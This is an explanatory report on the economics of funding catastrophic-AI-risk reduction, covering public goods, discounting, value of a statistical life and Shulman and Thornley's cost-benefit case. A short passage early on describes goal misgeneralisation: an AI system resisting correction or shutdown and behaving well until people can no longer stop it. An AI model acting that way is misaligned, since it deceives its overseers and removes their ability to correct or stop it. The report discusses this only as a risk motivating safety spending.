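# Justifying public and philanthropic spending to reduce catastrophic AI risk

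## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Governments and charitable foundations spend money to reduce the risk of a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and philosophers have offered several justifications for such spending. Some use the standard analysis applied to road safety and pollution, while others draw on moral theory about people who do not exist yet. They lead to quite different conclusions about how much spending is enough.

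In July 2026 the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit that does research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The staff hope either to make faster progress towards alignment that people can trust more, or to find out why alignment is hard.

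At first, Coefficient is the only funder. If the research works, it will benefit everyone whom an AI disaster would otherwise have killed, nearly all of whom have never heard of Resolution. It will also benefit people not yet born and AI companies, which can use Resolution's published work for free.

Governments also buy this sort of thing with taxpayers' money. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) for its AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems and develops technical standards for reducing their risks. Some of the taxpayers paying for this think the danger is imaginary, and most of the people who might benefit live in other countries.

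### What the money is meant to prevent

Catastrophic risk is the probability of an event that kills a large share of humanity, though writers differ on how large. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, sets the threshold at 5 billion deaths. Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Shulman and Thornley take their definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, and under it a catastrophe is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia.

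Neither category contains the other. A war that killed 6 billion people but left survivors who rebuilt would be catastrophic without being existential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential while killing comparatively few. The choice of term can also change an estimate substantially. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, fifty times higher. Papers also define the terms differently. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) applies "catastrophic" to any risk that could cause death on a global scale and "existential" only to extinction.

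For an economist, the important difference between extinction and other catastrophes is that no recovery follows extinction. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, makes this point in an Australian Treasury lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Output falls in a depression or a war, but people then rebuild. Extinction ends all consumption, production and wellbeing, so the loss is everything that would have followed.

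AI could lead to either kind of disaster through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, somebody sets out to do harm and a capable system helps, for instance by supplying specialist knowledge of pathogens or speeding up their design. The British government accepts in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) that more capable systems create new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity". Loss of control could arise because developers train a system by rewarding outputs that score well, and a system can score well in training while pursuing something its developers did not want. Shulman and Thornley give the example, from 2022, of a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage, but kept heading right when researchers moved the coin. That hardly matters in a game, but the worry is that a system that can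 plan and act in the wider world would resist correction, because being switched off would stop it reaching its goal, and would behave well until people could no longer stop it.

### Three questions with separate answers

Arguments for spending on AI safety often shift between three questions: why markets supply too little protection against such disasters, whether the protection is worth what it costs, and who may rightly be required or asked to pay for it. The shift is easy to miss because the same facts are relevant to all three.

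If markets supply too little AI safety, some additional spending could do good, but this does not show that any particular £120 million of spending would. A government could spend the money on tests whose results no developer acts on, leaving the market failure as large as before. Conversely, benefits that exceed costs do not by themselves show that the market has failed or that the state should step in. Smoke alarms, for example, are well worth their price, and shops already sell plenty of them.

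Knowing that a measure is worth its cost also doesn't settle who should pay for it. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is too expensive for the United States acting alone but worth funding for a group of countries that agreed to split the cost, even though it does the same amount of good in both cases.

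Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and some longtermists hold that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that based its policy on that premise would have reason to raise taxes steeply and cut pensions and medical care for minute reductions in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it, and their argument does not depend on the moral premise being false. Someone could believe the sacrifice would be worth making and still deny that a state may impose it on citizens who disagree.

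A right to spend money also doesn't show that the spending is worthwhile. Coefficient is free to give its money to alignment research, but that freedom is not evidence that the research is worth $160 million. Similarly, someone can be confident that AI developers should pay to reduce the dangers they create without knowing how much reduction they should pay for.

### Expected value and externalities

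All three questions involve outcomes that may never happen. The usual way to measure such outcomes is expected value, which is found by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of losing £1,000 is an expected loss of £10.

This report measures changes in probability in percentage points. A fall from 1.0% to 0.9% is a fall of 0.1 percentage points, even though it removes a tenth of the risk. If the event would kill 5 billion people, that fall prevents 5 million deaths in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, since the event will either happen and kill billions or not happen at all. Philosophers dispute whether such an average is the right guide to a gamble that humanity takes only once.

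An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. If an AI company saves $10 million by skipping a safety test, and this imposes $30 million of expected harm on outsiders, the $30 million is an externality. Skipping the test benefits the company but leaves the world as a whole $20 million worse off. When the benefits of safety work fall on outsiders, companies tend to do too little of it. A company will not spend $2 million on a safety technique that is worth $1 million to itself and $50 million to everyone else.

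Outsiders can sometimes protect themselves by bargaining with the company, suing it or voting for a government that will regulate it, but unborn people can do none of these things. As the Australian Treasury lecture points out, they also have no market in which to show how much they value survival. Their interests affect today's decisions only as far as living people choose to consider them. Externalities of this kind partly explain why private spending on safety is low. The theory of public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from, explains much of the rest.

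### Willingness to pay and the cost-benefit test

To compare a safety programme's benefit with its cost, economists express the benefit in money. They measure it by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain something. Someone who would buy a smoke alarm at £30 but not at £31 has a willingness to pay of £30. Researchers estimate willingness to pay by asking people, or by observing what they buy and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. The method applies to AI safety programmes because the thing obtained can be a smaller risk of death. Its obvious weakness is that a poor person who values her life as much as a rich person does will offer less for her safety because she has less money.

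A project passes the cost-benefit test if the combined willingness to pay of everyone affected exceeds its cost. For example, suppose Ann and Ben are each taxed £50 to fund a £100 project. If Ann would pay £150 for it and Ben would pay nothing, the project passes because their total of £150 exceeds the £100 cost.

Ben, however, is £50 worse off. Ann has gained £100 on balance, so she could repay his £50 and still be better off. The test requires only that she could repay him, even if she never does. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939. Its defenders say that over many projects the losers in one will be winners in another, and that governments can correct unfair results through the tax system. Critics reply that Ben is still worse off if Ann doesn't repay him.

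The gap between possible and actual compensation is unusually wide for AI safety. Many people who gain from British spending live abroad and pay no British tax. People born in the next century can compensate today's taxpayers only indirectly, by inheriting and servicing public debt. So even if a programme passes the test by a huge margin, the test does not address the complaint of a taxpayer who objects to funding it.

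Whether a programme passes also depends on whose willingness to pay is counted, which economists call standing. Shulman and Thornley count only Americans in their main calculation, but they say there is a case for counting foreigners too, and note that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon dioxide emissions. A programme that fails when an analyst counts only one country's residents may pass easily when the analyst counts everyone.

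Officials do not have to treat a benefit-cost ratio as final. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* commits the British government to making clear in its appraisal guidance that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value for money.

### Discounting

Safety spending happens now, while any benefits come later. To compare amounts at different dates, analysts use discounting, which reduces a future amount by a set percentage for each year of delay. At 3.5% a year, a benefit of £100 ten years from now counts as £70.89 today. Discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation, which analysts have to do first.

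The 3.5% is the standard British rate for the first thirty years of a project, as of February 2026, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) shows how officials build it up:

- 0.5% for impatience, the plain preference for having benefits sooner;
- 1.0% for what the Treasury calls "catastrophic risk";
- 2.0% because people will probably be richer later, so that an extra pound will matter less to them.

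Officials leave out the last component when the benefit is health or life, since a year of life is not worth less to someone with a higher income. This lowers the rate to 1.5%, and the £100 then counts as £86.17. It would count as about £51 at 7%, the rate that Shulman and Thornley use in their most cautious calculation. A benefit ten years away can therefore count for over two-thirds more at one rate than at another, and a benefit a century away can count for many times more. The Treasury lowers its standard rate to 3.0% after year thirty and to 2.5% after year seventy-five, because it is unsure what the components will be so far ahead. These figures may change following an independent review of the whole approach, published with the government's response in HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

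The Treasury's allowance for "catastrophic risk" covers unpredictable disruptions that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. It also includes a small premium because a project's benefits tend to rise and fall with national income. It is not an official estimate that billions of people have a 1% chance of dying each year.

### A change in a probability

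A government or foundation that spends money to reduce catastrophic AI risk hopes to lower the probability of a catastrophe. People can't see or use a lower probability the way they can a road or a vaccine.

Shulman and Thornley claim that a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They illustrate this with a huge collection of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing as often as our evidence makes it likely. By their estimate, the programme prevents a catastrophe during the decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. In the rest, the government spends the same money, but either no catastrophe was coming or one happens anyway. People living through a quiet decade could not directly tell whether the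 programme had prevented a catastrophe. The Australian Treasury lecture calls the benefits of prevention "probabilistic and often invisible", and notes that a government succeeds at it by ensuring that nothing dramatic happens.

Coefficient's grant is one step further removed from reducing risk. Resolution will produce research, which lowers the probability of disaster only if the people building AI systems use it. Even a demonstration that alignment is harder than developers had assumed, a result the grant allows for, would make nobody safer until some developers slowed down or changed their methods because of it.

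## Safety as a public good

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from. National defence is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* adds that people can't opt out of such a good. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe fits this description well. One person's added safety doesn't reduce anyone else's, and nobody who paid for it could withhold it from others. It also protects people who don't believe in the danger as much as those who do.

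Safety research is less purely a public good than the safety it produces. A developer can stop rivals from using a technique by patenting it or keeping it secret, but those rivals still benefit from the lower risk when the developer uses it.

### Samuelson's condition

The economist Paul Samuelson set out how much of a public good to supply in a 1954 article. It was two and a half pages long and, according to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, did not contain a single example. For a private good such as bread, each buyer compares what another loaf is worth to him with its price. One more unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its cost has to be compared with what it is worth to all of them together. Supply should grow until

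MWTP₁ + MWTP₂ + … + MWTPₙ = MC

where MWTP is a person's marginal willingness to pay, meaning willingness to pay for one more unit, *n* is the number of people, and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of producing that unit. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with reaching the same condition earlier.

Suppose a $10 billion programme cuts everyone's chance of death by 1 in 100,000, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million. That value is the amount people are willing to pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The programme is then worth $100 to each person, which comes to $33 billion for 330 million Americans but only $500 million for a country of 5 million people.

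Now suppose that each further $10 billion achieves half as much as the $10 billion before it. The second $10 billion would be worth $16.5 billion to Americans, and the third $8.25 billion. Counting only the benefits to Americans, the government should stop at $20 billion, because the third $10 billion would cost more than it is worth.

More than one amount can satisfy the condition. Bergstrom imagines two people, Claude and Dorothy, who divide a fixed sum between private spending and a public good that Claude cares about more. If they have equal private incomes, it is efficient to spend three-fifths of the sum on the public good. On Bergstrom's equations, that fraction rises toward two-thirds as Claude's share of the private money approaches the whole, and falls toward half as Dorothy's does. The efficient amount of AI safety likewise depends on whether the people who care most about it are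 rich or poor.

### Why separate buyers stop short

Nobody would pay $10 billion for $100 worth of personal safety. Small donations are no better from a selfish point of view. A donor who gives $100 covers one part in 100 million of the cost, and if the benefit rises in proportion to the money, she gains a ten-thousandth of a cent's worth of safety. She may still give out of concern for others, but not for the reason people buy smoke alarms, which is to protect themselves.

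Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Bob and Sally, who would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, they get no station, although both would prefer to share the cost of one.

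Charging people what they say the good is worth to them does not solve the problem, because each has a reason to understate the figure and let the others make up the difference. Hammond reports that Samuelson thought this incentive made voluntary public finance fail as surely as the market, and that he offered no workable alternative. The sum on the left-hand side of Samuelson's condition exists, but nobody can observe it directly.

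A large country can come out ahead by paying for the whole programme itself. The United States would gain $33 billion from a $10 billion programme, a net benefit of $23 billion even if no other country contributes. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett argues that if a good is all-or-nothing and one country's benefit exceeds the whole cost, somebody will probably supply it. He thinks polio vaccines met this test, with the United States gaining the most. If only the combined benefit exceeds the cost, countries have to coordinate their contributions, as European states did to build the physics laboratory CERN. In the AI example, a country needs more than 100 million people for its own benefit to exceed the cost. The country of 5 million would lose by buying the programme alone, and more than twenty countries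 of its size would have to share the cost before they benefited as a group.

Even so, a large country that counts only its own benefits will buy less safety than is worthwhile for the world. If all 8 billion people valued the first step at $100, it would be worth $800 billion, and seven steps would be worth their cost instead of two. Most people are much poorer than Americans and would pay less, so $800 billion is too high. But even at a tenth of that figure, the third step would be worth $20 billion, twice its cost, and the United States would not buy it if it counted only the benefits to Americans.

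Two large countries may also each wait for the other to pay, because each would gain $33 billion from the other's programme but only $23 billion from its own. According to a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, even goods that a single nation could supply tend to be undersupplied, because leaders prefer that some other capable country bear the cost.

### Across borders and generations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to human survival in *Existential Risks* (2002), which described reductions in existential risk as global public goods that the market may undersupply. Toby Ord, whom the Australian Treasury lecture cites, adds that existential risk combines the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate with that of making policy for future generations.

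A state can tax people who would rather not contribute, but no world government can tax states, so an agreement between them has to give each a reason to keep it. Barrett explains in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods why this gets harder as more countries take part. If Canada and the United States agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one cheats, the other can credibly threaten to start polluting again. When many countries share a good, carrying out such a threat may harm the punishing countries more than it benefits them. Other governments, for example, went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States had refused to join. An AI safety agreement would face the same difficulty, because a government that dropped its own precautions to punish a cheat would endanger its own citizens.

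The gap between generations is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that climate change is a free-rider problem for nations, which last long enough to suffer from their own emissions, but apparently not for individuals. Old, rich people who burn fuel today mostly harm others, and would not have been better off if their whole generation had held back. No bargain among the living would make all of them better off. AI risk is only partly like this, because a catastrophe could come soon enough to kill the people now deciding how much to spend. The $33 billion in the example comes entirely from living Americans, so any value placed on later generations would add to the existing shortfall.

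In the Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh names five forces that keep spending on survival too low. They include future people's inability to pay for their own protection, countries' hope that others will pay, and the way markets reward innovation. Leigh treats the probability of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that markets build the first faster than the second. A company that makes a more powerful model earns money or a strategic lead from it, but much of the benefit of a better safeguard goes to rivals and to people not yet born.

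His fourth force is uncertainty about the risk. Insurers and fire brigades can plan around the yearly chance of a house fire, about 1 in 300, because fires happen often enough to measure it. Human extinction has no such record, so governments may underestimate the risk. The fifth force is political. Politicians win few votes for prevention that voters can't see, and an individual voter gains almost nothing by studying a danger she has so little influence over.

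Some of these explanations are weaker than others. Leigh acknowledges that the first force operates only if future people's wellbeing counts morally. Uncertainty explains less than he suggests, because a government with few past cases to go on could just as easily overestimate a danger and overspend on it. He also argues that uncertainty calls for more spending because nobody gets a second try after extinction. That may be a good reason to value the spending more, but it doesn't explain why there is too little of it. The political force most qualifies Barrett's rule, because a country can fail to act even when it would gain by acting alone. Rich countries had a strong interest of their own in preparing for a pandemic, yet many lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020.

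### Best efforts and weakest links

The American programme works in the example because its benefit doesn't depend on what anyone else does, which isn't true of all safety work. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, but that it could also be the largest or smallest single contribution.

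Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each. The climate depends on total emissions, so no country can fix it alone. One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Smallpox eradication required success in every country. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, everyone else's work could have been undone.

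A published alignment method is similar to the asteroid case. If one laboratory publishes a method that works, every developer can use it, and a dozen inferior methods add little. One funder's money may therefore be enough. Resolution began with a single funder, but this is no objection to the grant, provided the research has a reasonable chance of success. It may still be worth funding several attempts, since nobody knows in advance which will work.

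Restraint in deployment, meaning a developer's willingness to hold back a system it can't show to be safe, resembles smallpox eradication in that the outcome depends heavily on whoever does least. If four developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a fifth has an 8% chance, and these chances are independent, the overall risk is about 9.8%. A foundation that persuaded the four careful developers to eliminate their risk would lower the total only to 8%, while persuading the fifth alone to do so would lower it to about 2%. Money spent on developers who are already careful does little to reduce the risk, and they are probably the ones most willing to accept it.

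The comparison with smallpox is inexact, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again everywhere, whereas an 8% risk is still better than 9.8%. Partial restraint therefore has some value, as long as the reckless developer doesn't take over the customers and staff that the others give up.

Many projects depend on both a best effort and a weakest link. Resolution's research helps only if developers use it, and a single company that rejects a new method as too slow or expensive could leave the risk almost unchanged.

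Hirshleifer's finding seems hopeful for weakest-link goods: undersupply tends to be milder when the smallest contribution decides the outcome, and worse when the largest does. Whoever contributes least to a weakest-link good reduces the amount he himself enjoys. With a best-effort good, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing and lose nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it.

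That seems to conflict with the asteroid example, which Resources treats as the easy case, but the stakes explain the difference. An asteroid would do so much harm to any large country that paying for the whole defence would plainly be worth it for that country alone. A best-effort good may have no buyer if no single buyer would gain enough to cover the cost.

I would be wrong, however, to extend Hirshleifer's hopeful answer to AI developers.

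His result applies when each participant loses by being the weakest link. No country gained anything by keeping smallpox, but a developer that deploys while others hold back may gain customers, and a state that does so may gain a military lead. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* covers "mutual restraint", or agreement on what states ought not to do, in a separate chapter from weakest links.

### When the danger is only probable

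In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how people pay for protection against a possible loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Six players each received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

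A fair share of the target is €20. A player whose €20 completes the fund keeps her other €20 for certain. If she contributes nothing and the fund fails, she may lose all €40. On average she keeps €4 if the chance of loss is 90%, €20 if it is 50%, and €36 if it is 10%. A player who cares only about her own money is therefore better off contributing when the risk is 90%, does equally well either way at 50%, and is worse off contributing at 10%.

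According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, contributions rose when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target. That is the worst way to fail, since the players have given up much of their money and still face the loss. Even at a 90% risk, only about half the groups succeeded.

When the risk of loss was 10%, a group that contributed nothing would keep €216 of its €240 on average, compared with €120 if it met the target. Its members were right not to pay unless they cared a great deal about the advertisement. Only the high-risk version gives clear evidence that people failed to buy protection that was worth its price to them. AI safety differs from both versions because people's lives are at stake, and they may pay a good deal to protect them even when the danger is small.

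Communication seems to help groups act against a shared risk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar game with groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, in which only some groups could exchange a minimal form of communication. As the title indicates, communication reversed inaction. Governments and AI companies may find it harder to reach agreement by talking, because they have commercial secrets and military rivals that players in a laboratory do not.

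The players in these games also knew exactly how much money they needed to raise, whereas nobody knows how much spending on AI safety is enough. Suppose the target in the 90% version could be anywhere from €60 to €180, with every amount equally likely, and five players have given €20 each. If the target were known to be €120, the sixth player's €20 would meet it, and she would keep €20 instead of the €4 she would average by not paying. With the target unknown, her €20 raises the chance of success only from one-third to one-half. On average she ends up with €11 if she pays and €16 if she does not. The other five face the same calculation, so each player has a reason to abandon the equal split.

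Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this problem in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

### Limits of the argument

Even if safety is undersupplied, a particular programme may not be worth its cost. If the $10 billion programme cut the risk of death by only 1 in 10 million, it would be worth $1 a person, or only $8 billion to the whole world, even at the American valuation. Every country would still have a reason to let others pay, but they would all be right not to fund it. Barrett says in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter that supplying an all-or-nothing good makes the world worse off when its global benefit is less than its cost.

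Not all safety work is undersupplied. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or leaks their files, so developers have commercial reasons to prevent both. A grant for such work may only replace money a company would have spent anyway. Leigh contrasts capability, which brings private gains, with safety, which brings mostly social ones. That contrast is more convincing for work that is useful only against catastrophes, such as checking whether a system would resist being switched off.

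Much of what safety budgets buy isn't a pure public good. Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that most government services, including roads, hospitals and police, get worse for one person as others use them. Hammond reports that Samuelson agreed and described his model as an extreme case with which real services could be compared. A government institute that tests AI systems is a mixed case. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, but an engineer who spends a week on one company's model can't spend that week on another's.

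People sometimes describe AI risk as a tragedy of the commons, in which unrestricted use destroys a resource that is open to everyone. Critics object that safety is more like a lighthouse than a fishery, because one person's benefiting from it doesn't leave less for others. The usual remedy for overfishing, giving someone the right to exclude others, also wouldn't work for safety, because nobody can exclude others from the benefits of human survival. Defenders of the comparison reply that the scarce resource is risk-taking. If the world can bear only a limited amount of risk, each developer who takes some leaves less for the others to take.

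The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding distinguishes contributing resources to a shared good from limiting one's own harmful conduct, and treats the tragedy of the commons as a special case of the free-rider problem. Reducing AI risk can involve both. Paying for alignment research resembles paying for a lighthouse, while holding back a dangerous system resembles catching fewer fish. If the problem is that each state fears what its rival will do with a more powerful system, more research funding won't remove the need for restraint.

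The free-rider model also assumes that people want the good and hope someone else will pay for it. Many people contribute nothing to AI safety because they don't believe in the danger. Under Samuelson's condition, their willingness to pay counts as zero, so it is correct to leave them out of the sum. But someone who does believe in the danger and wants to avoid paying has an incentive to claim disbelief too.

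## What a smaller chance of death is worth to people alive today

Whether the $10 billion safety programme in the last section was worth funding depended on the value of a statistical life, which the example assumed was $10 million. Economists estimate that value from surveys and wages. A researcher might ask 10,000 people how much each would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. If the average answer is $1,000, the group would pay a total of $10 million to prevent one expected death. This doesn't mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for $10 million, and few of them could raise that much to avoid certain death.

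Wage studies measure how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. Suppose roofing and carpentry take similar skills, but a roofer's chance of a fatal accident is 3 in 10,000 a year and a carpenter's is 1 in 10,000. If roofers earn $2,000 a year more, they accept an extra risk of 2 in 10,000 for $2,000, which again comes to $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists fit an equation to data on thousands of workers:

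wage = a + b × risk of death + c × other features of the worker and the job

The number b is the difference in pay that goes with a difference in risk, all else equal, and serves as the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Both methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and those who mind danger least are most likely to take dangerous jobs, so wages may understate the pay other people would want for the same risk. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

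The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department adjusts the figure for inflation and real income growth. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.8 million for 2021, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Health and Human Services both used about $12 million.

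### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley use these values to argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent, they get a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They assume any full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, although Shulman thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than some other researchers do.

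The programme they propose includes vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in five steps:

1. A catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in one, if it happens, is at least 5/9.
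2. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 deaths in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays the whole cost at once and the whole benefit comes ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

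The benefit is more than one and a half times the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if only those people were counted.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these numbers to be unfavourable to their own conclusion. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, and they also try the department's main 2021 value with a lower discount rate.

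| Cut in risk (percentage points) | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit ÷ $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

The larger ratios depend mostly on the cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, a judgement that Shulman and Thornley don't defend in detail. A cut that size would remove over a quarter of the 1.85% risk they start from, which is a lot to expect of one country's programme.

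The programme does worse if the analyst values years of life instead of lives. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year, a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. They object that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and has stayed the same since the mid-1990s despite inflation. They also believe that many individual measures would still pass at that value.

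### What the AI work alone would have to achieve

Only about 3% of Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs are for AI, although on Ord's figures AI accounts for more than half the risk. The costs come to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of the itemised total is for pandemics, including $176.4 billion for ten years of the biodefence spending in the Biden administration's 2023 budget and $122.4 billion for the wastewater network. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risks and the same for AI safety and governance.

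Shulman and Thornley do not divide the 0.1 percentage points among the parts of the programme, so the AI research might account for most of the reduction or none of it. The pandemic measures also have a separate justification that AI research lacks. Economists have put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. That argument relies on an observed frequency of about one such pandemic a century, and there is no comparable record for AI disasters.

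The chapter does not test the AI work separately, but the break-even point can be calculated from its figures. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of spending on AI pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The whole $400 billion programme has to cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century implies about 1% a decade at a constant rate, and the AI work would need to remove only about 1/680 of that risk.

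The 1 in 65,000 figure is a threshold, not an estimate of what the research would do, so the AI work may not be the bargain it appears to be. Research that helps developers build more powerful systems sooner could even increase the risk.

### Why the calculation leaves out future generations

The $646 billion includes nothing for people who would never be born if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley leave them out deliberately. They point out that many people reject the longtermist premise that this loss would be far worse than the deaths of people alive today, and they object that the premise would justify almost any sacrifice by living people for a small reduction in the risk. If officials counted the loss of all future generations as 1,000 times as bad as the American deaths in the calculation, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $646 trillion, about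 twenty times what the American economy produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could spend such sums by paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or by building underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. Slower technological progress might also leave people without cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley consider such a policy hopeless in practice because voters would reject it, and they add that imposing it against citizens' wishes would be wrong.

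They also argue that longtermists would give up little by accepting the ordinary cost-benefit test. Many of the measures that best reduce existential risk, including AI safety research, already pass it because they protect living people, and further measures would reduce the risk by less and less. In their hypothetical example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and a wastewater network would halve the second, so either measure alone would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once the network is running, safer research would cut it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

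Refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe are an exception, since they would do little for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend only as much on these as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. They want longtermists to commit to this limit in private as well as in public. Otherwise, voters may fear that longtermists in power would exceed the limit, and may exclude them from policymaking altogether.

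The argument is persuasive against a government that gives future generations overwhelming weight, but a government could give them limited weight instead. American agencies under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden counted damage from greenhouse gases up to 500 years ahead, and citizens did not have to give up their pensions as a result. The claim that longtermists would lose little is less secure than the claim about voters, because it depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and the pathogen example uses made-up numbers.

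### Objections to the calculation

Critics who discussed a draft of the chapter online doubted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify such a large programme. One pointed out that the result depends on America's size and wealth. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government values preventing a death at much less, roughly £2 million. At the British Treasury's 1.5% discount rate for risks to life, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points ten years from now would be worth about £66 billion to Britain's 69 million people. The programme would cost roughly £300 billion, so Britain could not justify paying for it alone.

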